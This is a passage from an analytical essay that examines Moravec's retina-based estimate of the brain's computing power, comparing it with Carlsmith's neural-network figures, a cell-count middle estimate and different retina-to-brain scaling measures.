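The figure of 100 instructions comes from experience with robot vision. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec reported that a tightly coded program took at least 160 seconds to subtract the local average from every point of a million-pixel picture. Computers in AI laboratories at the time ran at roughly a million instructions per second, so the program used about 160 instructions per pixel. A filter with 50 weights needs a similar number, with 50 multiplications and 50 additions. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec raised the figure to "a few hundred."

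These numbers are reasonable for applying one filter to one picture, but they allow little for the other things a ganglion cell's circuit does, such as keeping track of earlier light, rectifying the signals of many subunits, or adapting.

The rate of ten per second is the weakest of the first three premises. Moravec chose it because people cannot tell separate pictures apart when they arrive faster than that. He acknowledged that people can still see flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second, but replied in 1978 that "special operators" detect the faster flicker. Those operators would also need computing power, and their signals would still have to travel along the optic nerve.

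A model needs at least two samples per cycle to represent a flicker, so 50 flashes per second require 100 steps per second. Modeling the retina's own circuits also requires short steps. The inhibition that silences object-motion cells lasts about 100 milliseconds, and a model with steps that long could not distinguish two simultaneous movements from two that came 60 milliseconds apart.

Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, assumed the faster rate of 100 center-surround computations per second, with 100 additions for each. For a million fibers, this comes to 10¹⁰ operations per second, ten times Moravec's figure.

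Moravec offered chess as independent support for his estimate of the brain's computing power. He rated Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction. If Kasparov could apply only a three-thousandth, the match would support an estimate of 10¹⁶ instructions per second.

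### What the neural networks cost

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) replaces Moravec's filters with two networks that predict how ganglion cells fire in response to natural scenes. Scaled up to a whole retina, one would need about 10¹³ FLOP/s and the other about 10¹⁴.

The cheaper one is the three-layer network from Baccus's group. It is a convolutional network, which means that each layer applies the same small set of filters at every position in the image. Its input is a film 50 pixels wide and 50 high, and at every step it uses the last 40 frames, spaced 10 milliseconds apart. Baccus gave Open Philanthropy an operation count for each layer. Here it is for a version that predicts 2,500 ganglion cells at once:

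| Layer | Units | Inputs to each unit | Operations per 10 ms step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 × 36 × 36 = 10,368 | 15 × 15 pixels × 40 frames = 9,000 | 187 million |
| Second | 8 × 26 × 26 = 5,408 | 11 × 11 × 8 = 968 | 10 million |
| Output | 2,500 ganglion cells | 5,408 | 27 million |

Each input requires one multiplication and one addition. The total is 224 million operations per step, or 2.24 × 10¹⁰ per second. Dividing by 2,500 gives about 9 × 10⁶ per second for each ganglion cell, and multiplying by a million cells gives 9 × 10¹², which Carlsmith rounds to 10¹³.

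The result depends heavily on how many cells share the network. Adding a ganglion cell enlarges only the output layer, so the compute per cell falls as more cells share the network. Baccus's experiments usually involved 5 to 15 cells. With 10, each cell would need about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, and a retina would need 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. With 676, another number Baccus suggested, a retina would need 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Carlsmith chose 2,500 but did not feel he had a clear basis for it.

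Much of the remaining cost comes from how the first layer handles time. Every unit multiplies all 225 pixels in its patch by separate weights for each of the 40 frames, and it does so again 10 milliseconds later, although 39 of those frames are the same as before. Many filters can instead be separated into a spatial part and a temporal part. The unit then adds up the 225 pixels of the newest frame, stores the sum, and combines the last 40 sums. This takes 225 + 40 = 265 weights instead of 9,000, so the layer costs

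9,000 / 265 = 34 times less.

The other two layers stay the same, so the total falls only to about a fifth, from 224 million operations per step to 43 million. The estimate for the whole retina falls from 9 × 10¹² to 1.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

Not every filter separates into a single spatial and temporal pair. If the surround responds later than the center, each needs its own pair, and the first layer's computation falls by a factor of 17 instead of 34. A filter that prefers one direction of motion also needs at least two pairs. Someone would also have to refit the simplified network to check that it predicts the cells as well as the original. But a large part of the 10¹³ may reflect a programming choice rather than the difficulty of the retina's task.

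Baccus also thought his group could simplify its networks by building in some of the nonlinear mechanisms found in real cells, because a general-purpose network needs many units to imitate them.

The second network, published by Batty and colleagues in 2017, is recurrent: its units receive their own earlier outputs as well as new input. This lets it retain information about past frames without storing the frames themselves. It takes a patch of 31 by 31 pixels, has two layers of 50 units, and needs about 10⁵ operations per step. Each step lasts 0.83 milliseconds, so the network runs about 1,200 steps per second and needs roughly 10⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith assigned all of this compute to one ganglion cell because he was unsure how it would scale, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a million cells.

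Batty's network was shared between cells, so that assumption probably makes the figure too high. The short time steps also raise it. At 100 steps per second, the same network would need about 10⁷ FLOP/s, almost exactly the per-cell figure for Baccus's network. The tenfold gap between Carlsmith's two estimates may therefore reflect the length of the time step more than the retina itself, though Batty's network would need refitting at the slower rate.

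Carlsmith treated both figures as weak evidence. A full model might need more computation than these incomplete networks, but he suspected that the networks used more operations than necessary. One popular image classifier takes in 224 by 224 pixels in three colors and, run ten times per second, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. That is half as much as Baccus's network uses, though the classifier's input has 60 times as many values. Carlsmith also found it surprising that the functions Moravec left out would multiply the required computation by 10,000 or 100,000.

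### A middle estimate

The computation required can also be estimated from the number of cells. Baccus suggested modeling the retina with roughly one simple unit per cell, each consisting of a linear filter and a threshold, or perhaps one unit for every two or three interneurons. In his interview with Open Philanthropy, Meister called one point-like model neuron per cell the extreme case and thought that regularities in the circuit would allow fewer.

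The estimate below follows this plan for bright light, when the rods contribute little. The cell numbers are round figures like those Baccus gave, and the operation counts are illustrative assumptions.

| Part | Number | Operations per step | Operations per second, at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting cones | 5 × 10⁶ | 20 | 1 × 10¹⁰ |
| Interneurons | 10⁷ | 50 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Ganglion cells | 10⁶ | 400 | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
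| **Total** | | | **10¹¹** |

The 20 operations for a cone are enough to update about three variables. Meister said a three-variable model gets light adaptation about 80 percent right. An interneuron uses 40 operations to weight and add 20 inputs, which leaves 10 for memory, gain and rectification. A ganglion cell pools 200 inputs at two operations each, which takes 400 operations.

Ten operations are enough for memory only if the model uses running averages. If x is the new input, y is the stored average and a is a fixed fraction, the update is

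y ← y + a·(x − y).

Updating a running average takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition, and older inputs fade without the model storing them. Two or three running averages with different speeds can produce a response that rises, falls and briefly reverses, as many retinal responses do.

A model that stores its filters explicitly needs much more computation. With 40 time steps for each of 20 inputs, an interneuron needs 800 weights and 1,600 operations per step instead of 50. The interneurons then perform 1.6 × 10¹² operations per second, and the total rises from 10¹¹ to a little over 10¹². A model that uses running averages could respond almost identically if the averages fit the cells' filters well.

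In starlight, the retina would need about three times as much computation as in daylight, because giving 95 million rods the same 20 operations at 100 steps per second would add 1.9 × 10¹¹ operations per second. Using steps of 1 millisecond instead of 10 would multiply both totals by ten.

A working model offers a partial check. Lewandowski, Marcireau and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Silicon Retina on Pixel Processor Array*, simulated a retina with center-surround filters, contrast gain control and separate ON and OFF spikes. It keeps at least seven stored values for every pixel. Apart from three steps that blur the image, its published algorithm takes about 40 operations per pixel. If each blur takes about 27, the total is near 120. With one pixel for each of 5 million cones and 100 steps per second, this comes to

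5 × 10⁶ × 120 × 100 = 6 × 10¹⁰ operations per second.

That is close to the middle estimate, although the model has only one class of bipolar cell and none of the specialized motion circuits. On a laptop's graphics chip limited to 70 watts, the model processed more than 30,000 frames of 256 by 256 pixels per second, not counting the time to move data on and off the chip. That is about 2 × 10⁹ pixel updates per second, four times as many as 5 million cones would need.

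### What the extra computations add

The middle estimate is 100 times Moravec's figure for the retina because it uses 100 steps per second instead of 10, and about 1,000 operations per fiber at each step instead of 100. The extra operations account for interneurons, pooling and adaptation.

Adding the computations described in earlier sections need not raise the total much further, because they share most of their parts.

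| Computation | What it adds to a model with rectified subunits |
|---|---|
| Response to fine texture | Nothing, because it uses the rectified signals already there |
| Timing of the first spike | Nothing, if ON and OFF inputs already have different delays |
| Motion anticipation | Nothing if existing inhibition produces it, otherwise a gain variable |
| Adaptation to light and contrast | One or more state variables per cell |
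| Timing of the omitted-stimulus response | A state variable for each weakening synapse, or for each cell if its synapses weaken together |
| Object-motion sensitivity | Wide-field amacrine units, which pool existing subunits |
| Direction selectivity | One-sided connections, and perhaps extra units for separate stretches of dendrite |
| Response to approaching objects | Amacrine units that inhibit the ganglion cell |

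A state variable is a number that the model stores and updates at every step, such as the fraction of vesicles left in a synapse. Each update takes about six operations, so giving one state variable to each of 10⁷ interneurons and updating it 100 times per second adds 10⁷ × 6 × 100 = 6 × 10⁹ operations per second, or 6 percent of the middle estimate.

Contrast gain control is almost as cheap, yet it changes the response considerably. In the model that Lewandowski and colleagues used, a bipolar cell's voltage V settles where the input current I balances a leak:

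I = (g + λ·V²)·V.

Here g is the resting leak and λ sets how strongly the leak grows with the response. If both are 1, an input of 2 gives a voltage of 1 and an input of 10 gives a voltage of 2, so five times the input only doubles the response. Computing the leak takes about six more operations per pixel, plus a blur.

Wide-field amacrine units take more computation because each has many inputs. If, hypothetically, 10,000 such cells each pooled 10,000 subunits, they would add 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, a fifth of the middle estimate. Ganglion cells that use the amacrine signal need only a few extra inputs.

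Computation in separate stretches of dendrite could add the most operations. Baccus recalled an estimate of about five independent units per neuron in the cortex. If every retinal interneuron also needed five units, the interneurons would require 2.5 × 10¹¹ operations per second and the whole retina about 3 × 10¹¹. Baccus thought dendrites might in principle require five layers in his network instead of three, but his group had not yet seen any improvement from adding layers.

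On these assumptions, none of the known computations comes close to increasing the required compute 100-fold. The main uncertainty in the middle estimate is whether such small units would predict real spikes well enough. Nobody has fitted a model of this kind to a whole human retina, and fixing the remaining errors in today's models could require more units or variables. But a device that only has to find edges and moving objects may not need even 10¹¹.

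### Five ways to measure a brain in retinas

Moravec's fourth premise depends on which measure is used to scale from the retina to the brain, and Carlsmith compared five. The table applies his rounded scaling factors to four estimates for the retina, with results in operations per second.

| Measure | Brain ÷ retina | Moravec (10⁹) | Middle estimate (10¹¹) | Convolutional network (10¹³) | Recurrent network (10¹⁴) |
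|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

Even the retina's size is uncertain. Moravec's 1998 paper describes the retina as less than a square centimeter in area and half a millimeter thick, which makes the brain at least 30,000 times as large. His 2000 article gives a width of two centimeters and a thickness of a tenth of a millimeter, for a ratio of about 48,000. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar instead used an area of 25 square centimeters and a thickness of 0.16 millimeters, for a volume of 0.4 cubic centimeters. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimeters is only 3,750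 times as large as that.

The ratio of neurons in the brain to neurons in the retina depends on whether we count photoreceptors. The brain has 10¹¹ neurons, so the ratio is about 1,000 if we include the retina's roughly 10⁸ photoreceptors and closer to 10,000 if we don't, because the retina has only tens of millions of other neurons. The synapse ratio is based on a figure of a billion synapses in the retina, which Carlsmith took from Sarpeshkar but could not trace to its origin.

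Scaling by synapses also assumes that synapses are as active in the rest of the brain as in the retina. In the middle estimate, a model of the retina updates its connections 100 times per second, because most retinal cells send continuous, graded signals. Most neurons in the brain communicate by spikes, and Carlsmith assumes that a typical synapse there receives only 0.1 to 1 spike per second. A program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives could therefore do 100 to 1,000 times less computation per synapse, so the highest figures in the table may be too high.

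In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), Anders Sandberg objected to scaling by volume because retinal and brain tissue differ too much in structure. He preferred to count neurons, which makes the brain 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's total might be 10 to 100 times too small, but his ratio implies that it is 10 to 100 times too large. Multiplying the retina's 10⁹ by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 10¹² to 10¹³, compared with Moravec's 10¹⁴.

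Sandberg had a separate argument for a higher number. He divided the cortex into about 10⁸ small columns of neurons, each linked to 1 percent of the others, giving 10¹⁴ links. If each link carried 100 spikes per second, the total would be 10¹⁶. If each spike takes one instruction to process, the cortex alone needs 100 times Moravec's figure for the whole brain.

Moravec replied that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice as large, using the same amount of material and energy, so natural selection should favor the most useful computation per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. He said one neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. He also rejected counting spikes, because the same number of switching events can produce very different amounts of useful computation.

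Moravec's example is a good reason not to count neurons, but it doesn't establish that volume is the right measure. If one large neuron can do the work of 50 small ones because it has more synapses, then synapses might be the better measure, and scaling by synapses gives a higher total than scaling by volume. His argument from evolution also assumes that the retina and the brain face similar limits, but the retina, unlike the rest of the brain, has to be thin and transparent.

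Moravec saw that this could bias his estimate in either direction. Vision is so important, and space in the eye so limited, that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, which would make 10¹⁴ too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't need to be transparent, which may have allowed better designs there and would make 10¹⁴ too low. Sandberg leaned toward the second possibility because the cortex can form dense connections in three dimensions, while the retina is nearly flat.

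### Is the cortex like a large retina?

Sandberg also called the retina highly optimized and stereotyped. It does one fixed set of tasks, while much of the brain learns new ones. Meister said that researchers had looked for sophisticated forms of learning in the retina, such as storing images, but had not found them. Chichilnisky agreed that the brain is probably much more plastic but expected the difference to be one of degree. Plasticity takes resources and can make a circuit malfunction, so he would not assume that every part of the brain is highly plastic.

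Learning all the time could roughly double the computation a circuit needs, because in the most common way of training artificial networks, a learning step takes about as much computation as using the network. But Carlsmith considered learning one of the largest uncertainties in estimates of how much computation the brain needs, because nobody knows which method the brain uses.

Baccus thought recurrence might be the trickiest difference between the retina and the cortex. Signals in the retina flow mostly in one direction, and models without feedback do well. Cortical areas send signals back and forth, which can produce oscillations and make the exact timing of spikes matter. A model might then need steps of 1 millisecond instead of 10, which would take ten times as much computation. Baccus still expected that programmers could track the timing without simulating detailed biology.

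A cortical neuron can also have tens of thousands of inputs, far more than the 20 or 200 assumed for retinal cells here. Scaling by synapse count rather than neuron count accounts for this difference. Cortical neurons may also be more complicated in themselves. But Meister said two simple model neurons, one for the cell body and one for the far end of the main dendrite, capture certain cortical cells fairly well, which only doubles the computation.

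A much higher figure comes from a deep network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained in 2020 to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The network needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ such neurons. This figure is a reason not to assume that a factor of two is enough, even though the network may be as wasteful as the retina networks seem to be and imitates everything the simulated cell does, whether or not the brain uses it.

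Despite these differences, several retina researchers are fairly sympathetic to the extrapolation. Meister did not consider the retina especially simple, since it has perhaps a hundred cell types and intricate wiring. He would accept an estimate scaled up from the retina as an upper limit on the difficulty of simulating a brain. He expected human-level AI to need less computation, because the brain uses many noisy neurons to represent what a computer can store as one reliable number.

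Asked whether modeling cortical neurons would take about as much computing power as modeling retinal ones, Baccus said "maybe" and thought a comparison by volume might work. He pointed out that many computations once attributed to the cortex turned out to occur first in the retina. Chichilnisky called the retina a reasonable starting assumption for what researchers will need to understand in the rest of the brain, but said that the data on the retina itself were not yet available and that, as a retina expert, he was biased toward seeing it as important.

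They support the general approach more than Moravec's number. Meister's upper limit holds only if the estimate for the retina is complete. Moravec's 10¹⁴ omits much of what the retina does, so Meister's reasoning doesn't make it an upper limit.

### Missing functions and bad scaling are different errors

If the middle estimate is roughly right, Moravec's figure for the retina is about 100 times too low, partly because he left out some functions. The network estimates are another 100 to 1,000 times higher, but much of that gap seems to come from how the networks were built and scaled up, so it does not measure how much computation Moravec missed.

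The scaling factor from retina to brain ranges from 10³ to 10⁶, and modeling the retina perfectly would not reduce this thousandfold uncertainty or make up for an error in the factor chosen. The estimate for the brain is the product of the retina's computation and the scaling factor, so errors in the two can cancel. For example, 10¹¹ operations per second for the retina and a ratio of 1,000 from counting neurons give 10¹⁴ operations per second for the brain, which is Moravec's answer. That agreement would not show that he was right, because it comes from raising one of his numbers and lowering another by the same factor.

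More work on the retina can reduce only the first error. The most useful experiment would be to find the smallest model that predicts ganglion cell responses to a given accuracy across many scenes and light levels. Published networks were mostly designed to predict as accurately as possible, with little attention to how much computation they need.

To reduce the scaling error, researchers would need to estimate the computation needed to do the job of a second part of the brain. Carlsmith tried this with the visual cortex, using networks that classify images. But the best network he cited explained only about half of the explainable variance in the primary visual cortex, and the visual cortex does much more than classify images. Without a reliable second estimate, researchers can't tell whether volume, neurons or synapses give the right ratio.

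### How recent estimates proceed

The retina plays a small role in recent estimates of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith gave more weight to counting spikes at synapses than to scaling up from the retina. He assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 spike per second at each, and 1 to 100 operations per spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance.

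*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ as its benchmark for a human brain, so it draws on the retina only indirectly, as part of the evidence he reviewed. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, counting synaptic events as operations, and puts the range in the literature at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) also works from counts of neurons and synapses. It cites an earlier range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ for emulating a human brain, where the highest figures assume much finer biological detail.

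Counting synaptic events avoids having to decide how many retinas are equivalent to a brain. But it requires an estimate of the number of operations per event, and Carlsmith's range for that number spans a factor of 100. The retina could help narrow this range because researchers can control its input, record its output and count its synapses. They could test how few operations per synapse a model can use before its predictions fail. The result would apply most directly to circuits that use graded signals, and less directly to the spiking synapses that make up most of the brain.
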